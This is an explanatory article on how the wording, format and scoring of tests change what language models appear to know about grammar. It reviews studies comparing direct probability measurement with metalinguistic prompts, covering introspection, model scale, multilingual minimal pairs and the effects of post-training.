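# How the Wording and Format of a Test Change What a Language Model Appears Able to Do

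## What does it mean for a test to resemble a model's training?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The wording and layout of a test affect how well a model scores. For example, a model may give the right answer when it has to complete an unfinished sentence, but the wrong one when someone poses the same problem as a question. This matters to linguists, who want to know what models have learned about grammar, and to safety evaluators, because a badly posed test could miss a dangerous ability. One hypothesis is that a test brings out more of a model's ability the more it resembles the text the model trained on. This hypothesis has known exceptions, and it is vague until we explain how training works and define "resembles".

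### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a model over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages and computer code, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a task called next-token prediction. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next in the text gets more probability.

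*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the model as computing P(next token | all tokens so far) and pretraining as minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and about 0.22 if it was 0.8.

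From these single predictions one can work out the probability of a whole piece of text, its string probability, by multiplying. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the general formula, which for three tokens is:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first token of a text, "keys" 0.001 after "The", and "are" 0.1 after "The keys". The string "The keys are" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or five in a million. If "is" gets 0.005 in the same place, "The keys is" has a probability of one in four million. Both probabilities are tiny and shrink with every extra token, so researchers usually add logarithms and compare strings of similar length. The informative quantity is the ratio between the two probabilities. Here the grammatical string is twenty times as probable as the ungrammatical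 one.

A base model has been through pretraining only, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or another question, since one question often follows another in exam papers. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that nothing in the pretraining objective refers to a question, an answer or a user. Developers train most models further to follow instructions, converse, refuse some requests or reason at length. The result is a post-trained model, the kind people use in a chat window.

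*Tracing LLM Behavior* cites 2025 evidence that many of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that the common later stages of training mainly make a useful output more likely on the first attempt. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared base and chat versions of the same models and found a similar pattern for language, where instruction training improved task performance but barely changed a measure of linguistic knowledge taken from the models' internal activity. If this is broadly right, a base model may have abilities that a plain question fails to bring out.

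### One item in five forms

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, introduce the problem with the choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are" because the subject is "keys", but the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb, and people also make mistakes on sentences like this. The table shows the item in five forms, ordered roughly from most to least similar to pretraining.

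| Form | Text the model receives | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw continuation | The keys to the cabinet | Whether "are" or "is" has the higher probability as the next word |
| Continuation after worked examples | The dogs near the fence are loud. The letter from the lawyers is late. The keys to the cabinet | The same comparison |
| Question about the next word | Here is an unfinished sentence: "The keys to the cabinet". Which word probably comes next? | The same comparison, at the point where the answer would start |
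| Lettered choice | Which verb fits after "The keys to the cabinet"? A. is B. are Answer: | Whether "B" has a higher probability than "A" |
| Chat instruction | A user's message asking the model to finish "The keys to the cabinet" with the correct verb and explain the choice | Whether the written reply settles on "are" |

The raw continuation uses direct measurement, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong text without asking it a question. The question about the next word is a metalinguistic prompt, which asks for a judgment about a piece of language. To answer correctly, the model has to process the question, apply what it has learned about agreement to a quoted fragment, and give the result elsewhere in the text. The lettered choice also requires the model to match a verb to its letter. The chat instruction requires it to compose a whole reply,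 which somebody must then interpret.

The order is based on judgment rather than measurement. Pretraining data contain plenty of grammar quizzes, so a lettered, workbook-style question may resemble that data more closely than three odd sentences in a row. The chat form comes last only because the hypothesis concerns pretraining; a post-trained model has also trained on many chat instructions.

### Three kinds of closeness

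Several things change on the way down that table, and writers on the subject often run three of them together.

One aspect of a test is its read-out, the way an evaluator gets an answer from the model. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.08 and "is" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.90 over "were", "in", a comma and everything else. An evaluator who compares the two verbs marks the item correct, because "are" is four times as likely as "is", but one who lets the model write by drawing words at random according to their probabilities will get "are" only about 8% of the time. Hu and Frank (2024) make the general point in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that a model's probability distribution after a given context is the same whether the evaluator forces a choice between fixed answers or lets the model produce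 one, and that production may fail to show a distinction that the distribution contains.

How a prompt looks is separate from how the answer is scored. Hu and Levy scored all their questions and instructions by the probabilities the model assigned, so only the wording varied. Prompts also resemble training text to different degrees. In one of Hu and Levy's question formats, the unfinished sentence comes at the very end, so a model that ignored the question could still complete it correctly. In another, the sentence comes earlier and the prompt ends with "Answer:", which removes that help. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to judge resemblance by eye.

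Then there is the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text. "Is" and "are" are both very common words, which makes the cabinet item a fairly clean one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give an example where things go wrong. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The likely reason is that people on Earth seldom have occasion to write about several moons. Their analysis treats the probability of a string s as a sum over the messages m that a writer might have in mind and over g, which records whether the writer puts the message into words grammatically:

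P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The last factor, P(m), is the probability that anyone would want to express that message, and it can outweigh the effect of grammar. Careful direct measurement therefore relies on minimal pairs, two strings that convey practically the same message and differ by a single error, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Comparing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself" would be unfair, because "he" is so much more common than "Cordelia" that the ungrammatical sentence may be more probable. Asking the model a question doesn't remove the problem. Hu and Levy cite work by McCoy and colleagues showing that models' replies to prompts are also highly sensitive to word probabilities.

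An evaluator can vary these three things separately. A format gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same items in two formats. If a model scores better on the raw continuation than on the chat instruction, the evaluator cannot tell from that gap alone whether the read-out or the wording mattered, because both changed. Comparing the raw continuation with the question about the next word is more informative, because the evaluator records the same two probabilities in each.

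### Competence and performance

If a model favours "are" as a continuation but writes "is" in the chat, it is unclear whether it has the grammar. Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence and performance in such cases, a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance is what someone does with it on a particular occasion, when memory, attention or nerves may interfere.

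Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that the distinction between performance and competence should apply to machines, and illustrates it with infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare measurably longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They have some understanding of falling, but their poor hand control hides it. The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot speak English, but perhaps only because they lack the right vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure was much stronger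 evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn syntax.

Language models face different obstacles. Hu and Frank use the psychologists' term task demands for difficulties a test adds that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, turning sums into word problems changes the task demands of an arithmetic test, whereas using bigger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can follow what a mistaken person thinks. It notes that a base model unable to reply in the required format may still show this ability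 in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects applying the distinction between competence (what someone knows) and performance (how well they use it) to language models. People stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but they know how such sentences work and often succeed with more time. Hu and Levy quote him as saying that when models fail "it is their competence that is at fault", and that "further time and resources are of no use" to them. They take him to mean that a model's design, weights and preceding text fully determine its next-word distribution, and that the model computes this distribution every time, unaffected by anything like tiredness or distraction. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, still classes models' errors as errors of competence. He also objects that humans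 distinguish what is correct from what is probable, while models output only probabilities. His example of something probable but incorrect is "The key to the cabinets were missing".

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a contrasting case. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at subject-verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no such preparation. He put a few examples in the models' prompts to match what the people had been given. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Like Firestone, Lampinen concluded that a comparison of abilities is fair only if the test conditions are fair.

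Katzir is right that a model's distribution is fixed once the weights and the text are. But the evaluator chooses the text, and the same weights gave a poor result without examples and a good one with them. The claim about time and resources has held up less well. Millière and Rathkopf point out that models often solve problems when they can write out intermediate steps and fail when they must answer at once. They also describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal computation before it produces a word. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and prompt, it favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

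Katzir's objection about probability is harder to dismiss. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's string probabilities reflect its competence and its replies to prompts reflect its performance. That is a reasonable working rule, but the moons example shows that a string's probability depends on both its grammar and how often people say such things, so measuring probabilities directly is also an imperfect test.

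The distinction can also be abused, since anyone can blame any failure on the format. Nim's case suggests that after a failure in one format, testers should remove the most likely obstacle and test again. A model that keeps failing after several such attempts probably lacks the ability. Worked examples in a prompt can teach a model something new, so a good score after them does not prove that the model already had the ability. This concerns a linguist more than a safety evaluator, since a malicious user could supply the same examples.

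Elicitation is safety evaluators' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can. It covers prompting, tools and further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Rewriting a question as text to continue takes little effort to add to that list, but scoring it by direct measurement requires token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its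 GPT-3.5 models.

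## Do models know more grammar than they can report when asked?

Five-year-old English speakers can form the plural of a noun they have just learned, but hardly any of them could explain what a noun is. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the mostly implicit knowledge that lets people speak from metalanguage, which is language about language. Linguists often study this implicit knowledge by asking adults for metalinguistic judgments, such as whether a sentence sounds acceptable. When chatbots appeared, some linguists asked them the same questions and took poor answers as evidence of poor grammatical knowledge. Hu and Levy ran the first controlled test of whether such answers accurately reflect what a model has learned.

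### Four tasks, each tested four ways

In the first task, word prediction, the model had to supply the last word of a sentence. Hu and Levy used 384 simple statements about things like accordions and butterflies, plus the openings of 222 American news articles from late March 2023, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. The second task, word comparison, used 395 pairs of sentences, one ending in a plausible word and the other in an implausible one, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

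The other two tasks used 735 minimal pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP, two collections of English grammar tests. In sentence judgment, models were asked whether a single sentence was "a good sentence of English". In sentence comparison, they were shown both sentences in a pair and asked which was better.

For every task, Hu and Levy compared one direct measurement with three metalinguistic prompts. Here are the four versions of a word-prediction item, with the prompts slightly shortened:

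| Method | Text the model received |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large |
| Simple question | What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence? A butterfly … |
| Instruction | You are a helpful writing assistant. Tell me the likeliest next word: A butterfly … |
| Complex question | Here is the beginning of an English sentence: A butterfly … What is the best next word? Answer: |

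In all four versions, the researchers recorded the probability of "wings" as the next word. For sentence judgment, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For sentence comparison, they compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the two sentences.

Direct measurement gave the best score for nearly every model and task, with scattered exceptions. In word prediction, the smallest model did best with the instruction, and one of the larger models did relatively well with the complex question, as did two OpenAI models in word comparison. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, the prompts scored about 0.8 at comparing sentences, compared with about 0.6 for direct measurement.

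The sentence-judgment task put prompting at a disadvantage because the prompt asked about one sentence at a time, while direct measurement compared the two sentences of a pair. A model that tended to answer "Yes" would get ungrammatical sentences wrong, even if it favored "Yes" less strongly for them than for grammatical ones. When the prompts instead asked for a comparison of the two sentences, their accuracy rose for every model that was performing above chance. Judging sentences in isolation therefore explains part of the gap, but direct measurement was still more accurate in the fairer English comparison.

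Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. If direct measurement strongly favours "arrow" over "interview", for example, a prompt that draws on the same knowledge should favour it strongly too. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Hu and Levy, in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, the preprint of the same study, give the averages across models and datasets:

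| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement weakens as the task and the prompt move away from next-word prediction. Their results broadly support this, but the decline is uneven. Most of it occurs between tasks about words and tasks about whole sentences. The wording of the prompt mattered only in the two word tasks. Agreement was also slightly higher for sentence comparison than for sentence judgment, although they ranked sentence comparison as the most distant task.

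The rows also correlate different quantities. The first row uses the probability of the one correct word, which will be high for predictable sentences and low for unpredictable ones under almost any method. The other rows use differences, for instance between a right and a wrong answer. Some of the drop from 0.79 may come from the switch to differences.

The result is hard to tie to pretraining in particular, because five of the six models had received further training. Only OpenAI's text-curie-001 was essentially a plain next-token predictor. The advantage of direct measurement was therefore not confined to base models. Two of the others were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and the remaining three were Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The Flan-T5 models had learned by filling gaps in text rather than by predicting the next token, so Hu and Levy approximated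 the probability of a sentence by hiding each word in turn. All six models are now obsolete. Worked examples might have narrowed the gap, but Hu and Levy gave the models none.

A question may reveal less of a model's grammatical knowledge than a measurement does if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that such models, when asked whether a sentence was acceptable, typically began by paraphrasing or translating it, and often lost the detail that mattered. A model that restates "Every child have studied" as "All the children studied" has corrected the error before judging it. This cannot explain Hu and Levy's results, because their models answered immediately.

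Hu and Levy do not want researchers to give up prompts. Some questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed, are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities. But they warn that a model that answers a metalinguistic prompt incorrectly may still have learned the rule.

### The dispute over eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) based the conclusion of *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* on models' errors when asked directly about grammar. They wrote or collected 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight phenomena such as agreement, adjective order and centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. They asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and an early version of ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model judged every sentence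 ten times, giving 2,400 answers in total.

When Dentella and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models were right 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered "yes" to 74.7% of the questions, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Text-davinci-003 answered "yes" most often, 89.1% of the time, and was right 55.6% of the time. That works out at correct answers for about 95% of the grammatical sentences and one in six of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers also varied when a sentence was repeated. Over ten repetitions, an average of 1.84 answers differed from the model's majority answer. Eighty human participants were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues took the errors as a sign of models "lacking competence over structural relations".

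Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the same sentences by measuring the models' probabilities directly. They paired each one with a sentence that used matching words and differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked whether the model gave the grammatical version the higher probability. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 now scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, which people also found difficult, scoring 47.1%.

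The probabilities also correlated with people's judgments. For each sentence people had judged, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues calculated the surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability, and subtracted the surprisal of its partner. The lower the result, the more people accepted the sentence, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of the "errors" looked like flaws in the answer key. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical.

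Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also asked the models again with the instructions people had received, which were to answer C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, beat the human participants. The gap between formats is very large for the davinci models, from near chance to near perfect on closely matched material, but the change of format also replaced single sentences with pairs.

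The original team objected to that replacement, briefly in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) and at greater length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a partner, so giving models pairs is a double standard. They also argue that if probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. Across 13 other models and two sets of sentences, the figure ranged from 55% to 61%.

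The original team also objected to how some replies had been scored. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had counted the final "C" as a correct answer. When the original team scored such replies as wrong, the davinci models again did worse than people, and still did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The test sentences had been online for some time by then, so the newer models might have seen them in training. The team also said it had never denied that models learn something about language, and had claimed only that the tested models could not recognise the limits of grammar as well as people can.

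Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answered the argument about cut-offs in 2025. As their moons example showed, a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. In an invented example, a model gives a sentence about the weather a log probability of −20, or −27 when it contains an agreement error. A sentence about medieval drainage gets −45, or −52 with the same kind of error. The model gives the grammatical version a higher probability both times, so it scores 100% on pairs. But the ungrammatical weather sentence is far more probable than the grammatical drainage sentence, so the best cut-off sorts only three of the four correctly. With ten pairs spaced out in this way, the best cut-off sorts 11 of the 20 sentences correctly, or 55%, while the score on pairs is still 100%.

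Sentence length alone prevents any probability cut-off from perfectly separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Sentences have no maximum length, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as the sentences get longer. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, both base models. They pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five datasets and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure and perfect separation gives 1. No scoring method exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for sentence length and word frequency. The same models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of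 minimal pairs. In English and Chinese pairs, the log probabilities of the two versions were correlated, as expected if both depend largely on the message they share.

So the lack of a cut-off is no evidence that a model lacks grammar, and comparing pairs of sentences is a reasonable way to test for it. Leivada and colleagues are still right that judging a single sentence is a real ability, which people have and the davinci models mostly lacked. Those models knew more about grammar than they could report, but that doesn't mean they could use that knowledge in every way a person can.

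Later results have weakened the original finding about asking. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) had post-trained models, including GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, rate English and Norwegian sentences. The models typically gave grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. GPT-4 was right every time on English parasitic gaps, where one question word is the object of two verbs, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" It scored 83% on English questions where the question word belongs to both halves of a coordination, such as "What did Mary buy and John sell?", but only 29% on the Norwegian equivalents. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its weaknesses are poor evidence of how current models perform.

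The two camps have since come to disagree about comprehension too. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that an earlier comparison overestimated people and underestimated models. On grammar, they report that model judgments previously marked wrong correlate with human ones. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came close to the textbook judgments when prompted to answer as an expert in syntax. Some disputed answers therefore seem to have been wrong only by a theorist's standards, which a model can apparently apply when asked to.

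### Do the answers come from the model's own probabilities?

These results may mean that a model's probabilities contain grammatical knowledge that the model reports inaccurately when asked. If so, its answers should still partly reflect its own probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

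Their grammar experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight metalinguistic prompts. Some prompts asked which of two sentences was better and others asked about one sentence at a time. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference was:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

When a prompt showed both sentences, the reported preference (ΔMeta) was the log probability of the answer naming S₁ minus that of the answer naming S₂, averaged over both orders. Each value shows which sentence the model favoured and how strongly.

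All the models beat chance with both methods, and most were accurate (the smaller ones did better under direct measurement and the largest when asked). Yet the two methods often went wrong on different items. Song and colleagues measured their consistency with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

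If two methods are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of items by chance. The observed kappa was about 0.25, which in this example would mean agreement on 86.5% of items, only 4.5 percentage points above chance.

A model with low consistency might still have weak introspection, which is Song and colleagues' term for special access to its own probabilities that an outsider lacks. Finding that a model's answers match its own probabilities better than another model's is not enough to show introspection, because models with similar training have similar probabilities and give similar answers, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore included near-copies. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random starting weights, and others were base and post-trained versions of the same model. If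 a model introspects, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict its near-copy's.

The researchers concentrated on 294 pairs hard enough to produce some disagreement among the models. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, though leaving out the easy items may have lowered it. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of its near-copies about as well as its own. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models, and then by just 0.03. After the analysis accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's match with itself was slightly lower than expected.

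A second experiment gave models a simpler task, choosing between two possible next words. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two types had no correct answer, so a model's choices could not match its probabilities merely because both were right. Again there was no sign of introspection. Song and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge they can express when asked, but that this differs from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities to sentences.

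The evidence supports that conclusion for these models and prompts, but a null result cannot show that no model introspects. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a larger, closed model or a different set-up might succeed. Their cleanest comparison, between models that differed only in their starting weights, could reveal introspection only through small differences in the models' direct preferences. Those preferences were so alike that their correlation was not significantly below a model's perfect correlation with itself. The prompts also included questions about English, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" A model could follow such a prompt by relying on what grammar books and online forums say, without drawing on its own probabilities.

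Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a model's answers as a noisy report of its probabilities, because a noisy report should still match the model's own probabilities better than another model's. Song and colleagues' models mostly answered the questions correctly, so they can't simply have misunderstood them. The models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best, but anyone can rerun the test on newer open models.

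Training may improve a model's ability to report on itself. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict features of their own behaviour, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a question. These models predicted themselves better than other models could, even after the others had trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the compared models may have been too different from each other. Binder and colleagues also report that the advantage vanished when a model had to predict whether hints would sway its answers, and that for some properties of longer responses the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. Both studies can be right, since Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves.

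For a linguist who wants to know what a model has learned from text, the answer to a metalinguistic prompt is indirect evidence, and minimal pairs are a safer starting point. Other people want the answer itself. Language learners ask chatbots whether their sentences are correct, and Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that some American judges have begun to consider asking them what the words of a law ordinarily mean. A metalinguistic prompt is the right test for these uses, which need accurate and stable answers. Schneider and Anastasopoulos cite work by Behzad and colleagues in which models' grammar judgments depended heavily on the language of the question, even when the sentence being judged stayed the same. In the legal studies they describe, the leading models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, but still sometimes gave an implausible answer when asked for a plain yes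 or no.

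## Does the gap close as models grow, and can it reverse?

If the demands of answering a question hide part of what a model knows, they should hide less as models become more capable. Hu and Frank borrowed this prediction from child psychology. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they understand, but it would miss much less of what a four-year-old understands.

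### Smaller models lose more

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model the same items in a more demanding and a less demanding format.

| Ability | More demanding format | Less demanding format | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (continuing a grid of digits) | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (z = 2.631, p = 0.009) |
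| Reflective reasoning (trick sums) | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | No significant change |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Direct measurement | Yes (t = 7.654, p = 0.005) |
| Grammar (minimal pairs) | Say which sentence is more grammatical | Direct measurement | Yes (z = 1.995, p = 0.0461) |

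The statistics test for an interaction between size and format, which here means that format mattered less in bigger models. Each p-value is the chance of finding an interaction at least that strong if size made no difference to the gap.

For every test except word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, which for an accuracy of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A model that scores 95% in one format and 80% in the other has a gap of about 1.56, while a model that scores 65% and 50%, also 15 points apart, has a gap of about 0.62. With this scale, the gap is less likely to shrink merely because both scores are approaching 100%.

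The trick sums were an odd case. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Smaller models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other wrong answers to both. Since the larger models were not better at these sums to begin with, the test was poorly suited to finding an ability that a format might hide.

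The grammar result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not hold in every model family. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to 50% at every size when asked about grammar, so their gap stayed roughly flat. Pythia's gap was also flat in the reasoning tests, perhaps because it trained on only 207 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as most of the others. Hu and Frank used only one question wording for each task.

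They then followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). The effect of format changed during training for both word prediction (t = 24.41, p < 0.0001) and analogical reasoning (z = 2.639, p = 0.008). Under direct measurement, word prediction improved quickly and then levelled off, while the score on the question kept rising. In analogical reasoning, scores on the forced choice between listed answers rose faster early in training than scores on written answers. The less demanding tests therefore revealed the abilities earlier, and someone who used only the harder tests would have concluded that the model acquired them later than it did. The same mistake is possible when researchers report that an ability "emerges" at a certain model size.

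### The same comparison in 101 languages

Hu and Frank's models are now several generations old, and their grammar items were all in English. Chen and Jumelet's *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 23 models from six families, each in a base and a post-trained version. It used MultiBLiMP, which has 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all testing whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. For the metalinguistic test, the prompt contained both sentences and an instruction to reply with the number of the grammatical one.

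Among the largest models of each family, direct measurement gave an average accuracy of 81.9% for base versions and 78.3% for post-trained ones, while asking gave 70.1% and 69.6%. The results from asking varied widely, from about 55% for the base Llama 3 model to 84% for the base Gemma 4, although direct measurement put those two within five points of each other.

Google's Gemma 3 family shows the gap shrinking with size (accuracies in per cent, gaps in percentage points):

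| Size | Base, direct | Base, asked | Gap | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, asked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.3 | 49.6 | 27.8 | 68.0 | 54.7 | 13.3 |
| 4B | 81.4 | 60.0 | 21.4 | 74.4 | 65.6 | 8.9 |
| 12B | 83.5 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 77.9 | 72.2 | 5.8 |
| 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 11.0 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |

Post-training roughly halves the gap at 27 billion parameters, mostly because the direct score falls by almost five points. The score for asking rises by less than one point, so little of the change comes from the model getting better at reporting what it knows.

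The pattern was less clear in other model families. Among post-trained Llama 3 models, the gap was about 21 points at 1 billion parameters and about 22 at 8 billion. Those models answered the question at or slightly above chance, and while a model is guessing, any improvement in its direct score widens the gap. This may also be why Hu and Frank did not see the gap shrink on grammar in Pythia and OLMo. The post-trained Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 78.2% directly and 50.7% when asked. Its base version scored 70.2% on the same question, so ignorance of grammar can hardly explain the post-trained model's failure. Chen and Jumelet had switched off the mode in which such models reason before replying, and how much it would have helped is unclear.

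The gap also depends on the language. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, including English and Russian, the post-trained Gemma 3 gap fell from 22.8 points at the smallest size to 3.8 at the largest. In the 36 languages with the least, it was 3.5 points at the smallest size and 4.7 at the largest. Direct accuracy in those languages was often close to 50%, so accuracy when asked could not be much lower, and a small gap doesn't mean that the model can report everything it knows. The estimates are also noisy for some of these languages, such as Tupinambá, which has only nine pairs.

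### What post-training costs

In all six families, the largest model's direct score was lower after post-training, by between 1.0 point (Qwen 3.5) and 9.5 points (Gemma 4). Raw points understate the loss for languages that a model knew less well to begin with, so Chen and Jumelet also calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that disappeared:

normalised loss = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 0.5)

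With the largest Gemma 3 model, the English score fell by 3.0 points from 99.2%, a normalised loss of about 6%. The Hebrew score fell by 7.9 points from 92.2%, a normalised loss of about 19%.

They also tracked individual pairs. The largest Gemma 4 model got 14.5% of all pairs right only before post-training and 2.9% right only afterwards. Losses outnumbered gains in every family. For example, after post-training, the Gemma model preferred "remains" in "Many details remain to be worked out". Of the 43 English pairs this model lost, 37, including this one, had no misleading noun between subject and verb.

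The lost pairs were mostly ones on which the base model's preference had been weaker. The median difference in log probability between the two sentences was 5.0 for pairs the model later lost and 8.0 for pairs it kept. The grammatical sentence had therefore typically been about 150 times as probable as the ungrammatical one in the lost pairs, and about 3,000 times as probable in the kept pairs. Weak preferences do not explain all the losses, because among pairs with the same difference in log probability, the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least web text as in those with the most.

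Chen and Jumelet's experiment cannot establish that post-training degrades grammatical competence, which is how they describe this result. They scored base models on raw text and post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, so both the weights and the surrounding text changed. Some of the loss may occur because an isolated sentence about unfinished details is unusual in a conversation. Scoring the post-trained models on raw text as well would separate the two causes.

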